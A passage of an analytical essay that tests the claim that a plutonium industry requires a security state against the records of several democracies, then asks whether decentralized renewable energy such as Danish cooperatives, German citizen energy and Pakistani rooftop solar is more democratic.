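Augustine, also a historian of German nuclear power, accepts the outcome but gives the protesters more of the credit. In her account, their lawsuits delayed projects and raised costs, and their ideas reached the wider public and then the large parties. The publisher of her book, *Taking on Technocracy* (2021), describes the exit as a popular revolt against political, economic and scientific elites.

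Uekötter faces stronger objections than hers. Traube lost his career, and it is hard to call the policing judicious when the Constitutional Court found a ban at Brokdorf unlawful and helicopters dropped tear gas on a crowd at Wackersdorf. The exit may also have been a mistake. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the coal burned in place of the closed reactors caused about 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. In a poll in April 2023, 59 percent of Germans thought the final closure was wrong. Uekötter's claim that Germany chose wisely is therefore much weaker than his claim that it chose democratically. Only the second claim matters for the argument that nuclear power imposes a political order, and the evidence for it is good, because voters, judges and state governments kept the power to stop the technology and used it.

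### Wrong, untested or averted

Neither country became the security state that critics had described. One explanation is that the critics were wrong. This is convincing for Jungk, who warned about nuclear power in general, because both countries ran ordinary reactors for decades and kept competitive elections and independent courts. Hayes is harder to refute because he was writing about nuclear power as the principal source of energy. It has never supplied much more than a fifth of American electricity or a third of German electricity, and its share of all energy has been smaller.

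Another explanation is that neither country tested the prediction. The United States never had commercial plutonium fuel on any scale, so its record is little evidence for or against premise 2, that only a security state can protect such fuel. West Germany went a little further, running a pilot reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe from 1971 to 1990, making plutonium fuel at Hanau and burning it in ordinary reactors. In 2001 investigators discovered that a worker dismantling the Karlsruhe plant had smuggled out a small amount of plutonium waste, so the critics were right about dishonest insiders. The authorities prosecuted him under ordinary criminal law. This is some evidence against premise 2, but the industry and the theft were too small to show what a government would do if it lost enough plutonium for a bomb.

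The warning may also have helped to prevent the outcome. The official reasons for the largest decisions do not support this, because Carter was worried about the spread of weapons, Congress about money, and the German utilities about the price of reprocessing. But protests and lawsuits had helped to delay German plants and make them more expensive, and people joined the protests partly because they feared an "atomic state", as well as accidents and waste. The influence is clearest in smaller decisions. The NRC commissioned Barton's study because of the debate over civil liberties, and it dropped loyalty clearances for reactor workers after objections that included privacy concerns. The warning may therefore have done some good even if the full danger would never have materialized.

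Americans lost some liberties even without a nuclear security state. Ira Glasser, then head of the American Civil Liberties Union, argued in *Nuclear Power, Rapid Technological Advancement, and Democratic Values* (1981) that conscription, secrecy and routine spying had been eroding the habits of liberty for decades, and that nuclear power was a dramatic example of this wider problem. After September 2001 the government secretly collected the telephone records of millions of people without a plutonium economy as justification.

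Under all three explanations, premise 4 is doubtful, at least as a general rule. Hayes thought a country that had invested heavily in nuclear power could not abandon it. But the United States had spent more than a billion dollars on Clinch River when Congress ended it, and Germany closed reactors that still worked.

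## Britain, France and Japan: democracies that separated plutonium

Britain, France and Japan had large amounts of civil plutonium to guard, unlike the United States and West Germany. Britain reprocessed spent fuel for seventy years, first to make plutonium for bombs and later to treat fuel from its power stations. France still reprocesses about a thousand tonnes of spent fuel a year. Japan separated about 7 tonnes of plutonium at a plant in Tokai, north of Tokyo, and sent much more of its spent fuel to Britain and France for reprocessing. All three countries held competitive elections throughout, so their experience is the closest thing to a test of whether a plutonium industry needs a security state.

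The table's civil plutonium figures are for the end of 2024 and come from *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), in which the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, summarizes government reports. The weapons figures are estimates from IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026).

| | Britain | France | Japan |
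|---|---|---|---|
| Separated civil plutonium in the country | 140.9 tonnes | 113.7 tonnes | 8.6 tonnes |
| Civil plutonium the country owns, at home or abroad | 116.8 tonnes | 99.3 tonnes | 44.4 tonnes |
| Plutonium in weapons or available for them | 3.2 tonnes | about 6 tonnes | none |
| Reprocessing in 2026 | Ended in 2022 | Continuing | Large plant unfinished |

Britain's civil plutonium would make more than 15,000 bombs at 9 kilograms each, the figure that analysts for the U.S. Congress used in 1977. The civil stockpile weighs 44 times as much as the plutonium in the country's weapons program.

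### Britain's nuclear police

Most British police officers do not carry guns, but in 1976 Parliament passed the Atomic Energy Authority (Special Constables) Act, which let the force that guarded nuclear sites carry them. Its officers could also escort plutonium in transit and pursue thieves outside the sites. Critics objected both to the guns and to how the force was held accountable. Local forces outside London answered to police authorities that included elected councillors, but the nuclear police answered to the Atomic Energy Authority, a part of the industry they protected, and only through it to the energy secretary and Parliament. *Nuclear Power and Civil Liberties*, by the social scientist Brian Martin (2015), quotes the television producer James Cutler, who in 1989 called the need for such a force "one of the more obvious threats to civil liberties" from nuclear power and noted that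 it had its own special investigation branch and could operate throughout Britain.

The Energy Act 2004 dealt with part of this complaint. In 2005 the Civil Nuclear Constabulary replaced the old force, under a police authority separate from the Atomic Energy Authority. The new authority answers to the energy secretary, and the inspectorate for other police forces also inspects the constabulary. The companies that run the sites still pay most of the cost. According to the Civil Nuclear Police Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026), the constabulary had more than 1,800 officers and staff at thirteen sites in March 2026. The 2004 act gave the constabulary's officers police powers at nuclear sites and within 5 kilometers of them. Elsewhere, they have those powers mainly to protect nuclear material in transit or catch someone who has taken it.

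The constabulary's work has recently spread beyond nuclear power. In April 2025 it took over the armed protection of four gas installations, and it also put armed officers on cross-Channel ferries for three months, according to the Civil Nuclear Police Authority's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025). It now supplies more than 60 percent of the extra armed officers that other forces can call on in an emergency. Its operating costs rose from £154.1 million to £178.7 million in a year, according to UK Defence Journal's *Nuclear police costs rise as stress cases nearly double*.

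This gives some support to the third premise of the argument about plutonium, that the security measures will reach the rest of society. A government that has trained an armed force for one purpose will find other uses for it. But armed Ministry of Defence police already guarded the gas sites, and over a hundred of them transferred to the constabulary. Guarding a gas terminal also does not involve treating the public as suspects, so this spread is much milder than the one Ayres predicted.

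### Detectives at the Sizewell inquiry

Britain's best-known case of spying on opponents of nuclear power involved private detectives. A public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast, opened in January 1983 and lasted about two years. During 1983 the security firm Zeus hired a detective agency in East Anglia to gather information on the objectors, and the agency passed some of the work to an investigator with a criminal record. *The Observer* exposed the operation in early 1985. Who paid for it is still unclear.

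Hilda Murrell, a 78-year-old rose grower who planned to testify about nuclear waste, was found murdered in March 1984. Campaigners and the MP Tam Dalyell suspected the security services on little evidence. In 2005 a court convicted a local man, who had been 16 at the time of the murder, on DNA evidence.

The Sizewell objectors were taking part in a lawful inquiry into a power station, and nobody has suggested that the detectives were looking for plutonium thieves. Whoever hired the detectives wanted information about opponents, as the American utilities had. MI5, the domestic security service, also watched nuclear critics. In 1985 a former officer, Cathy Massiter, disclosed that it had tapped the telephone of a leading member of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Because the campaign opposed nuclear weapons, the case is better evidence about the politics of those weapons than about civil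 plutonium.

### Ending reprocessing without ending the guard

Britain closed its newer reprocessing plant in 2018 and its older one in 2022, mainly because customers had left and storing spent fuel was cheaper. In 2011 the government had preferred to turn the plutonium into mixed-oxide fuel. In January 2025 it decided instead to immobilize the British-owned stock, as IPFM's *United Kingdom plans to immobilize civilian plutonium* (2025) reports. This means locking the plutonium into a solid from which it would be hard to extract, and then burying it. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, said that indefinite storage "leaves a burden of security risks" for future generations, according to World Nuclear News' *UK opts for disposal of plutonium inventory*.

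Britain gave up reprocessing after spending billions of pounds on it, which counts against premise 4, that a country will keep the technology. But it still has the plutonium, which will need armed guards until engineers have immobilized the last of it, probably decades from now. Weinberg's worry about vigilance over generations looks well founded, though the vigilance has not required a security state.

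### Plutonium on French roads

France is the closest match to what Ayres feared. The plant at La Hague, on the Normandy coast, separates roughly 10 tonnes of plutonium a year. Trucks carry the plutonium oxide about 1,000 kilometers to a factory at Marcoule, in the south, which makes it into mixed-oxide fuel for some twenty reactors. Campaigners have put a typical load at about 150 kilograms, enough for sixteen bombs. Moving 10 tonnes a year in loads of that size takes more than one shipment a week. France still separates plutonium faster than it uses it, and the stock it owns grew by 3 tonnes in 2024.

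Armed gendarmes escort the trucks, and the state treats the details as secret. In February 2003 Greenpeace activists stopped one of the trucks in Chalon-sur-Saône to show that they could find it. That July the government issued an order that made information about the protection of nuclear materials a national defense secret. It replaced the order with a revised one in January 2004, after protests that the wording could cover almost any information about nuclear transport. This secrecy has a plausible security purpose, since thieves could use the timetable to plan an attack. It also makes it harder for people along the route to object to the shipments or check that they are safe.

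French police have used more violence against protesters than police in Britain or Japan. On July 31, 1977, tens of thousands of people defied a ban and marched on the site of the Superphénix breeder reactor at Creys-Malville, east of Lyon. Police fired grenades, one of which killed Vital Michalon, a 31-year-old teacher. Other people lost a hand or a foot. In January 1982 attackers fired five rockets at the unfinished reactor and did little damage. In 2003 Chaïm Nissim, a former Green politician from Geneva, admitted taking part in the attack. Ayres had expected an armed attack on the plutonium industry to bring emergency rule, but France did not impose it. The reactor had no fuel yet, though, so the attackers could neither steal plutonium nor cause a nuclear accident. A government that included the Greens decided in 1997 to close Superphénix.

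### The investigation at Bure

France's most intensive surveillance of nuclear opponents has taken place around Bure, a village in the east where the government plans to bury its most radioactive waste, including waste from La Hague. In June 2017 protesters set fire to a hotel there that housed people working on the project, and in July prosecutors opened an investigation for criminal conspiracy. The investigation cost nearly a million euros, according to Reporterre (2021), an environmental news site that examined the case with the newspaper Mediapart. Investigators tapped 29 people and recorded more than 85,000 conversations and messages. Lindgaard (2017) reported in *Bure* that a gendarme's grenade gravely wounded a young man's foot at a protest that August, though the local authorities rejected the protesters' account of the violence.

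Seven people stood trial in June 2021, and the court convicted most of them. A deputy who opposes the waste site later said, in a speech in the record of the Assemblée nationale, that the courts had acquitted the last three defendants on June 5, 2025, after eight years. Even so, the three had spent those years as suspects, and people who were never charged also had their calls recorded.

Opponents of the site have had mixed results in court. In CEDH's *Association Burestop et autres* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that French judges had wrongly refused to hear one association, but it rejected the other associations' complaints. France's highest administrative court later upheld the project and found that the public had been able to learn about it and comment (Conseil d'État, *Storage of radioactive waste*). In August 2026 the local prefect imposed police measures on a festival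 of talks, films and shows near Bure. The Tribunal administratif de Nancy (2026) refused to stop the police from filming it with drones and a helicopter.

Ayres would have recognized these methods, but perhaps not the reason for using them. When the wiretaps began, the site at Bure was an underground laboratory that held no nuclear waste, so there was nothing to steal. The police were investigating arson and protecting a government project. They have used similar methods against opponents of reservoirs and motorways, which suggests that the methods stem more from the French state's approach to protest than from the properties of plutonium.

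### Japan's unfinished plant and its unarmed guards

Japan has been committed to reprocessing for decades, with little result. Its breeder reactor, Monju, started up in 1994 and leaked sodium in December 1995. The operator released edited video that hid the extent of the damage, and the reactor stayed shut for more than fourteen years. In 2016 the government decided to dismantle it, citing cost, after spending more than a trillion yen on a reactor that had run for only about 250 days. By then the cover-up had destroyed much of the public's trust.

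Japan Nuclear Fuel, a company owned mainly by the electric utilities, began building a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in the far north, in 1993. It has postponed completion 27 times, and the region's governor expects it to miss the current deadline of March 2027 too, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The company plans to separate 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the fiscal year that starts in April 2027 and 3.2 tonnes a year by fiscal 2030, according to IPFM's *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). IPFM's *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025) reports that the official estimate of the total cost has reached 15.6 trillion yen.

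Japanese reactors used no new mixed-oxide fuel in 2025. At the end of that year, about 9.9 tonnes of the country's plutonium were in Japan and 34.5 tonnes were still in Britain and France, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association.

For a long time Japan guarded its plutonium less heavily than American officials thought wise. According to diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks later published, American officials raised the lack of armed police at Tokai, and Japanese officials replied that the threat did not justify them. Private guards in Japan cannot carry firearms, so armed protection depends on the police and the coast guard. The police began guarding power stations after September 2001. Operators also had no formal system for checking whether their workers were trustworthy until the late 2010s.

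Security at ordinary reactors had serious gaps as well. In 2020 a worker entered the control room at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear power station, with a colleague's identity card. The regulator did not allow the plant to operate from 2021 until the end of 2023. It is less strict about some other measures. In August 2026 it extended the deadlines for building mandatory antiterrorism facilities, which allowed at least one reactor to avoid a shutdown, according to Ziegler (2026, *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken*).

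Japan kept tonnes of plutonium for decades with fewer precautions than Ayres thought any government would accept. It may have been lucky. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, wanted nuclear weapons and looked for uranium on a sheep station in Australia. There is no good evidence that it tried to steal plutonium in Japan, but its members included scientists, and it was the kind of group Ayres had in mind.

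### What happened when plutonium went missing

Ayres doubted that bookkeeping could detect theft, and the record supports him. In 2003 Japan admitted that its plutonium accounts for 25 years at Tokai were 206 kilograms short, about 3 percent of the expected total. Officials later attributed most of the gap to radioactive decay and to plutonium that had gone into the waste. In early 2005 Sellafield, Britain's main reprocessing site, reported that its accounts were short by 29.6 kilograms, enough plutonium for more than three bombs. That April, workers there discovered that dissolved fuel containing about 160 kilograms of plutonium had leaked from a broken pipe over several months onto the floor of a sealed concrete cell.

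None of these discoveries led to home searches or emergency powers, though Britain fined the operator £500,000 for the leak. Nobody seriously thought thieves had taken the plutonium, so the cases are poor evidence of what a government would do after a real theft. They are better evidence on whether only a security state can protect plutonium. Thick walls and intense radioactivity protected the leaked fuel from thieves even while the instruments and accounts failed to show where it was. Physical barriers can make up for bad accounting without anyone investigating the workers' politics.

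### Ayres's predictions compared with the record

| Measure Ayres expected | Whether it appeared | How widely | Whether nuclear material was the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting of workers | Yes, in all three countries, though late and lightly in Japan | People with access to sensitive areas or material | Yes, along with the risk of sabotage |
| Surveillance of the public | Yes, in Britain and France | Objectors at Sizewell and activists at Bure, not the general population | Apparently not; the targets were opponents of a reactor and a waste site |
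| Wider search powers | Partly; British nuclear police can pursue thieves off site, and French police searched activists' homes at Bure | No country searched whole areas for stolen plutonium | Yes for the British power, no for the French searches |
| Martial law | No | France's state of emergency from 2015 to 2017 came closest and covered the whole country | No; it followed the terrorist attacks in Paris |

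Of the four, only vetting clearly appeared because of nuclear material in all three countries, and it applies to workers who chose the job. The table includes only what has become public, and covert surveillance may never become public. A program large enough to watch a whole population for plutonium thieves would be hard to hide for fifty years, but a government could easily hide a few dozen more wiretaps.

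### Martin's case that nuclear power threatens freedom

Martin takes a more pessimistic view of this kind of record. He argues that nuclear plants are large, expensive and dangerous, which makes them targets for terrorists, criminals and enemy armies, and that government surveillance of possible attackers spreads to lawful critics. He lists cases from Turkey, India, Britain and Germany, and adds that he knows of no security measures against critics of energy efficiency or small-scale renewable power. In *Nuclear Power and Antiterrorism* (2007), he also accused politicians such as George W. Bush of inconsistency for praising small government while promoting a technology that needs a more powerful state.

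His comparison with renewables is a good test in principle of whether nuclear power attracts more repression than other sources of energy, but there is at least one counterexample. In 2014 the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* reported that police in Ogaki, in central Japan, had collected personal information about residents who opposed a wind farm and had passed it to the developer, a subsidiary of an electric utility. A court ruled in 2024 that this was illegal. A wind farm contains no material for a bomb, and the police were apparently worried about a protest movement. Some of the residents had also opposed nuclear power.

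Another weakness of Martin's list is that it does not count the protests that passed without surveillance or violence. The list shows that democracies with nuclear power sometimes abuse critics, but not that the technology requires them to. Bure is strong evidence that the problem did not end in the 1980s. Martin's argument is most persuasive as a compatibility claim, that large, secretive projects the state considers vital tend to worsen its treatment of opponents.

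### Submarines and the missing debate

Andy Stirling and Philip Johnstone, who study technology policy at the University of Sussex, write about a different kind of damage to democracy. In *Understanding the Intensity of UK Policy Commitments to Nuclear Power*, Cox, Johnstone and Stirling (2016) asked why British governments planned up to 16 gigawatts of new reactors when other low-carbon sources were becoming cheaper. A strong domestic industry could not explain it, because Germany had a larger and more successful nuclear industry and was leaving nuclear power. They examined policy documents and parliamentary inquiries and interviewed people involved. In 2003 the government called new reactors unattractive, but by 2006 it spoke of a nuclear renaissance. In the same period, military planners were pressing to keep the skills and suppliers needed to build nuclear-powered submarines, including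 those that carry Britain's nuclear weapons.

Cox and colleagues conclude that the commitment is hard to explain fully without the submarines. They think officials, engineers and companies had interests that favoured the same policy, and they do not allege a conspiracy. They also think energy policy documents never mentioned the military reason, so voters could not debate it. *A Global Picture of Industrial Interdependencies Between Civil and Military Nuclear Infrastructures* (Stirling and Johnstone, 2018) extended the argument to other countries with ambitions for nuclear submarines.

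The timing in 2003 to 2006 suggests a military motive but has other possible causes. Britain was becoming a net importer of gas, energy prices were rising and climate change was becoming a more urgent political issue. Cox and colleagues accept that several explanations probably played some part. Finland built a large new reactor though it has no nuclear submarines, so a country can want nuclear power without a military motive. Still, the link between the civil and military sectors is now acknowledged fairly openly. In December 2020 President Emmanuel Macron told workers at a French nuclear foundry that there would be no military nuclear power without civil nuclear power, and no civil nuclear power without military. The British government also now openly discusses how the two sectors can share skills.

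If Stirling and Johnstone are right, citizens paid for reactors without hearing one of the main reasons for them. That harms democracy even without police surveillance, but it does not support the claim that plutonium requires a security state. The secrecy came from governments' wish for nuclear submarines, which they chose not to explain. They could have admitted the connection between the reactors and the submarines without helping thieves or foreign navies.

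France has become somewhat more open about nuclear decisions. In 1974 its government adopted a huge reactor program without a vote in parliament. In 2026 the state organized a public debate on the company newcleo's plans to build a reactor in the Loire valley and a factory for its plutonium fuel in the Aube, southeast of Paris. Speakers from a campaign called Stop Newcleo and from a pro-nuclear group took part in an online session in May with 99 participants, according to the transcript in the Commission particulière du débat public's *Débat public « Deux projets nucléaires dans l'Aube et en Indre-et-Loire »* (2026). Such debates do not bind the company or the government.

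### How far the test reaches

France is the strongest example of liberty surviving alongside a plutonium industry. Reactors supply about two-thirds of its electricity, a larger share than in any other country, and trucks have carried plutonium on its roads for decades. Voters have changed the governing party many times, newspapers report on what the police do at Bure, and courts sometimes rule against the state. Britain reprocessed fuel on an industrial scale with similar freedoms. The two countries are strong evidence against the claim that only a security state can run a plutonium industry without a known theft of bomb material.

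But they did it on a smaller and more concentrated scale than Hayes and Ayres imagined. France has one large reprocessing site and one factory for mixed-oxide fuel, both run by a single, mostly state-owned company. That is close to the concentrated industry that Ayres thought would threaten liberty less. No democracy has tried to guard an industry as large as American critics projected in the 1970s.

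## Whether decentralized energy is democratic

Many opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s wanted small solar, wind and other renewable systems that households and towns could run themselves, partly for political reasons. Hayes argued that nuclear power would bring authoritarian control, and he and others thought small-scale renewable energy would suit a free society.

### Lovins's soft energy path

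Amory Lovins, an American physicist who represented Friends of the Earth in Britain, gave this idea its best-known form in *Energy Strategy* (1976), an article in *Foreign Affairs*. He expanded it into a book, *Soft energy paths* (1977). The article compares two routes for the United States over the following fifty years. On the "hard" path, which official plans assumed, the country would have 450 to 800 reactors and 500 to 800 huge coal-fired power stations by 2000. The "soft" path would combine efficient use of energy with renewable sources, and use fossil fuels sparingly until those sources were ready.

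Lovins defined soft technologies by five criteria. They use energy that flows whether or not anyone captures it, such as sunlight and wind. They are diverse, so many modest sources together make up the supply. People without special skills can understand and use them. Their size and location match the need, and so does the quality of the energy they supply. Lovins illustrated the last criterion with electricity, writing that using it to warm a room was like "cutting butter with a chainsaw". A power station that burns fuel turns about two-thirds of the energy into waste heat, and he thought only 8 percent of American energy use needed electricity for anything beyond low-temperature heating and cooling.

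A solar panel is therefore not soft in itself. Lovins rejected government plans for huge solar collectors in the desert because they would supply the wrong kind of energy on the wrong scale.

He also sketched how much energy the country might use. The table compares figures from his article with actual use in 2000, about 99 quads (quadrillion British thermal units).

| Figure for US energy use in 2000 | Quads | Difference from actual use |
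|---|---|---|
| Most official projections | 130–170 | 31–72% too high |
| Alvin Weinberg's institute at Oak Ridge | 101–126 | 2–27% too high |
| Lovins's soft path | 95 | 4% too low |
| Lowest projection before a National Research Council panel | 70 | 29% too low |

In *What Can History Teach Us?* (2002), Craig, Gadgil and Koomey reviewed dozens of forecasts and found that almost every other forecaster had considered such low energy use implausible. But Lovins's curve was already falling by 2000, while actual use had grown 1.7 percent a year during the 1990s, so the close match was partly luck. He was also much too optimistic about supply. His sketch had soft technologies meeting virtually all American energy needs by 2025, when fossil fuels still supplied about four-fifths. In *A trip down the soft energy path*, his look back after forty years, Lovins acknowledged that renewables had taken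 off roughly 35 years late. He blamed hostile federal policy and said that his sketch had shown what was feasible and was never a forecast.

### The economic claim and the political claim

Lovins argued that large power stations waste capital. He estimated that a new nuclear plant needed $200,000 to $300,000 of investment to deliver the energy of one barrel of oil a day, while saving the same amount often cost $3,500 or less. He was right that efficiency was cheap and that Americans would use far less energy than planners expected. But small systems are not always cheaper. Large solar farms now usually produce electricity at a lower cost than rooftop panels.

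His political claim does not depend on these figures. He wrote that nuclear power would still be unattractive if it were "clean, safe, economic, assured of ample fuel, and socially benign". Large projects need so much money, labor and land that he expected governments to requisition these resources. A distant technical elite with close ties to government would run the system, and customers could not influence them. The grid would also be fragile. Lovins thought a single rifleman could probably black out a typical city, and that governments might respond with "stringent controls akin to a garrison state".

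The grid is fragile even when nobody attacks it. On April 28, 2025, a chain of voltage faults blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal within seconds. Spain declared an emergency in several regions, but engineers restored nearly all the supply by the next morning, and the country did not become a garrison state. Solar panels had been supplying more than half of Spain's electricity just before the failure. Most rooftop panels shut off too, because their electronics disconnect them when the grid fails, so owning a panel did not make a household independent. Ukraine is better evidence for Lovins. Since 2022 Russian missiles have repeatedly hit its large power stations, and the country has turned to small generators and rooftop panels, which are harder to destroy.

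Lovins denied that the soft path would need coercion, because a government can use tax incentives to get people to insulate their roofs. Nuttall, in *Nuclear Renaissance Requires Nuclear Enlightenment*, warned that deep cuts in carbon emissions without nuclear power might require unpopular limits on how people live, and that minorities would organize against "green authoritarians". In 2023, around the time Germany closed its last reactors, its government proposed that new heating systems should run on at least 65 percent renewable energy. After a fierce public backlash, the governing parties weakened the law before passing it. Nuttall was right to expect resistance, but in this case ordinary politics dealt with it. Germany would still have needed to replace gas boilers if it had kept the reactors.

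### What the solar advocates claimed

Hayes (1977) writes in *Energy*, a pamphlet adapted from his book, that dispersed solar sources are "more compatible than centralized technologies" with equity, freedom and cultural pluralism. This claim is about compatibility with the society around the energy system, and it is consistent with a dictatorship also using solar power.

But Hayes also wrote that appropriate energy sources are "necessary, though not sufficient" for important social and political goals. This is a requirement claim in the other direction, that a society cannot reach those goals without the right energy. If freedom is one of the goals, France is a counterexample, since it has stayed free with a centralized nuclear industry. If the goal is equity or local self-government, the claim is harder to refute, though Hayes did not say how much of either he had in mind.

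Winner expected the social consequences of renewable energy to depend on both the hardware and the institutions that people built around it, and joked that they might find ways to "turn this silk purse into a sow's ear". In *Can Renewable Energy Artifacts have a Global Politics?*, Raman thinks that industrial-scale wind and solar have proved him right. She describes an "energy democracy" movement whose members want communities to own and control their energy and do not trust large companies to lead the change. The history of solar power also gives little reason to think it inherently democratic. Johnson's *Turn on the Sunshine* links its development to imperial expansion and the Cold War as well as to environmentalism.

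### Scale, ownership and decision

The word "decentralized" can refer to small scale, local ownership or democratic decision-making, and an energy system can have any of these without the others. Small scale means each installation produces a modest amount of energy near where people use it. Local ownership means the people who live nearby own the installation and receive the income. Democratic decision-making means the people affected have a say, either directly or through representatives they can remove.

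| Case | Small scale | Local ownership | Democratic decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middelgrunden wind farm, Denmark | No | Yes | Yes, through a cooperative and the city |
| District heating in many Danish towns | No | Yes | Yes, customers elect the board |
| Rooftop panels in Pakistan | Yes | Yes | No, each owner decides alone |
| Rooftop panels under China's county program | Yes | Often not | No |
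| Dubai's solar park | No | No | No |

### Denmark's wind cooperatives

Middelgrunden, a row of 20 large turbines in the sea off Copenhagen, shows that ordinary people can share ownership of a large wind farm. According to the International Energy Agency's *Denmark community ownership of renewables*, 8,650 Danes raised 23 million euros for half of it, an average of about 2,700 euros each. The city's utility owned the other half.

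Danes had similar arrangements long before modern turbines. *Consumer (Co-)Ownership in Renewables in Denmark* describes how municipalities founded the electricity and heating companies in large cities, while consumer cooperatives founded them elsewhere. Cooperatives and municipalities still own local grids and district heating companies, which pipe hot water to whole neighborhoods. Wind power came to a country that already had the institutions Winner considered important, so Denmark's experience is better evidence for the value of cooperatives than for the claim that turbines make a society more democratic.

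Citizens owned more than half of Danish wind capacity in 2016, according to The Australia Institute's *Community owned wind lessons from Denmark*. This figure combines several kinds of citizen ownership, which people often confuse, according to *The past present and uncertain future of community energy in Denmark*. A farmer who owns a turbine alone counts as a citizen owner, but the neighbors have no vote on how he runs it. From 2009 the law made developers offer local residents at least 20 percent of the ownership of new wind projects. In 2020 Denmark replaced that right with other measures, including a yearly payment to nearby households from the income of new turbines.

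### German citizens and the auctions

Germany offers a fuller test because renewable energy there grew from a fringe source into the main source of electricity. Biallowons and Philipp (2026), in *Akteurs- und Netzwerkanalyse der Bürgerenergie in Deutschland*, trace citizen energy to wind farms that farmers and other local people financed in the 1990s. A 2000 law guaranteed a fixed price for renewable electricity, which made the investment safe enough for small investors. Cooperatives gained the most because they let many people take part, with one vote per member.

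From 2017, operators of larger projects had to compete in auctions, in which the lowest bids won. Auctions are riskier for a cooperative than for a large company, even if both can build at the same price. If every bid has an even chance of winning, a cooperative with one project has a 1 in 2 chance of losing everything it spent on planning, while a developer with ten projects has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning nothing.

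Most of the decline in citizen ownership came before the auctions. Private citizens and farmers owned more than half of Germany's renewable capacity around 2009, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Share of private individuals involved in renewables production falls in Germany*. Their share was down to 42 percent by 2016, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Citizens own one third of German renewables capacity* (2018), and 40 percent in 2019. The government had cut the guaranteed prices several times before 2016, and banks, funds and utilities had begun to invest heavily. The citizens' share fell partly because total capacity grew so fast. In 2019 their 40 percent came to about 48 gigawatts, far more than they had owned a decade before.

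| Owner of Germany's renewable capacity in 2019 | Share |
|---|---|
| Private citizens | 30.2% |
| Energy companies, including the three largest | 17.2% |
| Project developers | 14.2% |
| Funds and banks | 14.1% |
| Other businesses | 13.2% |
| Farmers | 10.2% |
| Others | 0.8% |

These figures come from *Gemeinsam gestalten und profitieren* (2025), a paper by the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a foundation close to the German Greens. The "private citizens" include both homeowners with rooftop panels and members of cooperatives, so the table does not show how much of the capacity is governed by vote.

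The first year of auctions also showed how easily companies can imitate local ownership. Parliament had given citizen groups easier terms, including the right to bid before getting a building permit. Groups that met the legal definition won more than 90 percent of the wind capacity auctioned in 2017, but commercial developers had organized many of them, and many of the winning projects were never finished. Parliament soon withdrew the permit exemption. Since 2023, genuine citizen groups have been able to build smaller projects without an auction.

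Renewables supplied 55.1 percent of German electricity consumption in 2025, according to *Erneuerbare Energien in Deutschland 2025* (2026) by the Umweltbundesamt, the federal environment agency. Citizen groups own a small part of the country's renewable capacity. Institut für ökologische Wirtschaftsforschung's *Bürgerenergie* (2025) estimates that about one wind turbine in fifteen belongs to one of 2,500 to 3,000 energy communities. In Berlin at the end of 2025, private individuals owned 92.5 percent of the solar installations but only 54.4 percent of the capacity, according to Umweltatlas Berlin's *Verteilung PV-Leistung und Anzahl aller (bestehenden sowie neuen) PV-Anlagen nach Eigentümertyp* (2026). Installations with other owners were therefore about ten times as large on average. Most Berliners rent their homes and have no roof of their own for solar panels.

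Local democracy can also work against renewable energy. RIFS Potsdam's *BePart* (2025) notes that Germans strongly support the energy transition in general, yet many resist wind farms, solar fields and power lines near their homes. In 2014 Bavaria required turbines to stand at least ten times their height from houses, which nearly stopped construction. The federal government later weakened such rules and required the states to set aside 2 percent of the country's land for wind power. Lovins predicted that building large power stations would set central authority against local autonomy. Wind power caused the same conflict because Germany needed thousands of turbines and long lines to carry their output south.

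### Solar power in authoritarian states

China had about 1,200 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2025, several times as much as any other country. Some of it is in huge complexes such as the one at Talatan, on the Tibetan plateau, which covers hundreds of square kilometers. Dubai, which has no elected legislature with real power, had nearly 4 gigawatts at a single solar park in the desert by 2025, and the emirate's utility buys all of the park's electricity. These are the large, remote projects that Lovins excluded from his definition, so they do not refute him, but they show that solar energy can suit centralized rule well.

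China's rooftop panels are stronger evidence against the idea that small scale favors democracy. In 2021 the government launched a program to cover the roofs of whole counties, and 676 counties joined. Local officials often chose a single company, usually state-owned, to do the work. Many households rent their roofs to companies that own the panels. Each installation is small and close to its users, but the residents did not vote on the program or elect the officials who ran it.

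Pakistan's solar boom is closer to what Lovins imagined, because millions of people bought panels for themselves. Grid electricity had become expensive and unreliable, while Chinese panels had become very cheap. Ember, a research group that tracks electricity, recorded imports of about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, equal to more than a third of the national grid's generating capacity. It estimated that solar supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity in the first four months of 2025. No ministry had planned the boom, and owners didn't need permission to install their panels.

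The country did not become more democratic as a result. In November 2025 Pakistan's parliament amended the constitution to put the army chief above the heads of the other services and give him lifelong immunity from prosecution. The panels had nothing to do with this, but the case shows how weak the tendency is. Households can take control of their own electricity while their government becomes less accountable to them. Hayes allowed for this when he wrote that the right energy sources are not sufficient.

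The boom also made electricity less equal in one respect. Suppose a grid costs 100 million rupees a month to maintain and 100,000 households share the bill, paying 1,000 rupees each. If the richest 30,000 buy panels and batteries and leave, the others must pay about 1,430 rupees each for the same wires. The rich can leave because they have roofs and savings, and each departure gives the remaining households more reason to go. In March 2025 a cabinet committee approved a cut in the price the grid pays for surplus rooftop power, from 27 rupees a unit to 10, partly to limit this effect. Panel owners objected strongly, and the government held back the change for further review. A cooperative or an elected town council could have shared the costs and benefits differently, but private buyers had no way to decide together.

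### Who makes the panels

Solar panels on a roof in Berlin or Lahore almost certainly depend on Chinese factories. The International Energy Agency estimates that China has more than 80 percent of the world's capacity at every main stage of production, from purified silicon to finished panels. This concentration comes partly from years of state support and partly from cheap coal-fired electricity, since purifying silicon uses a lot of power.

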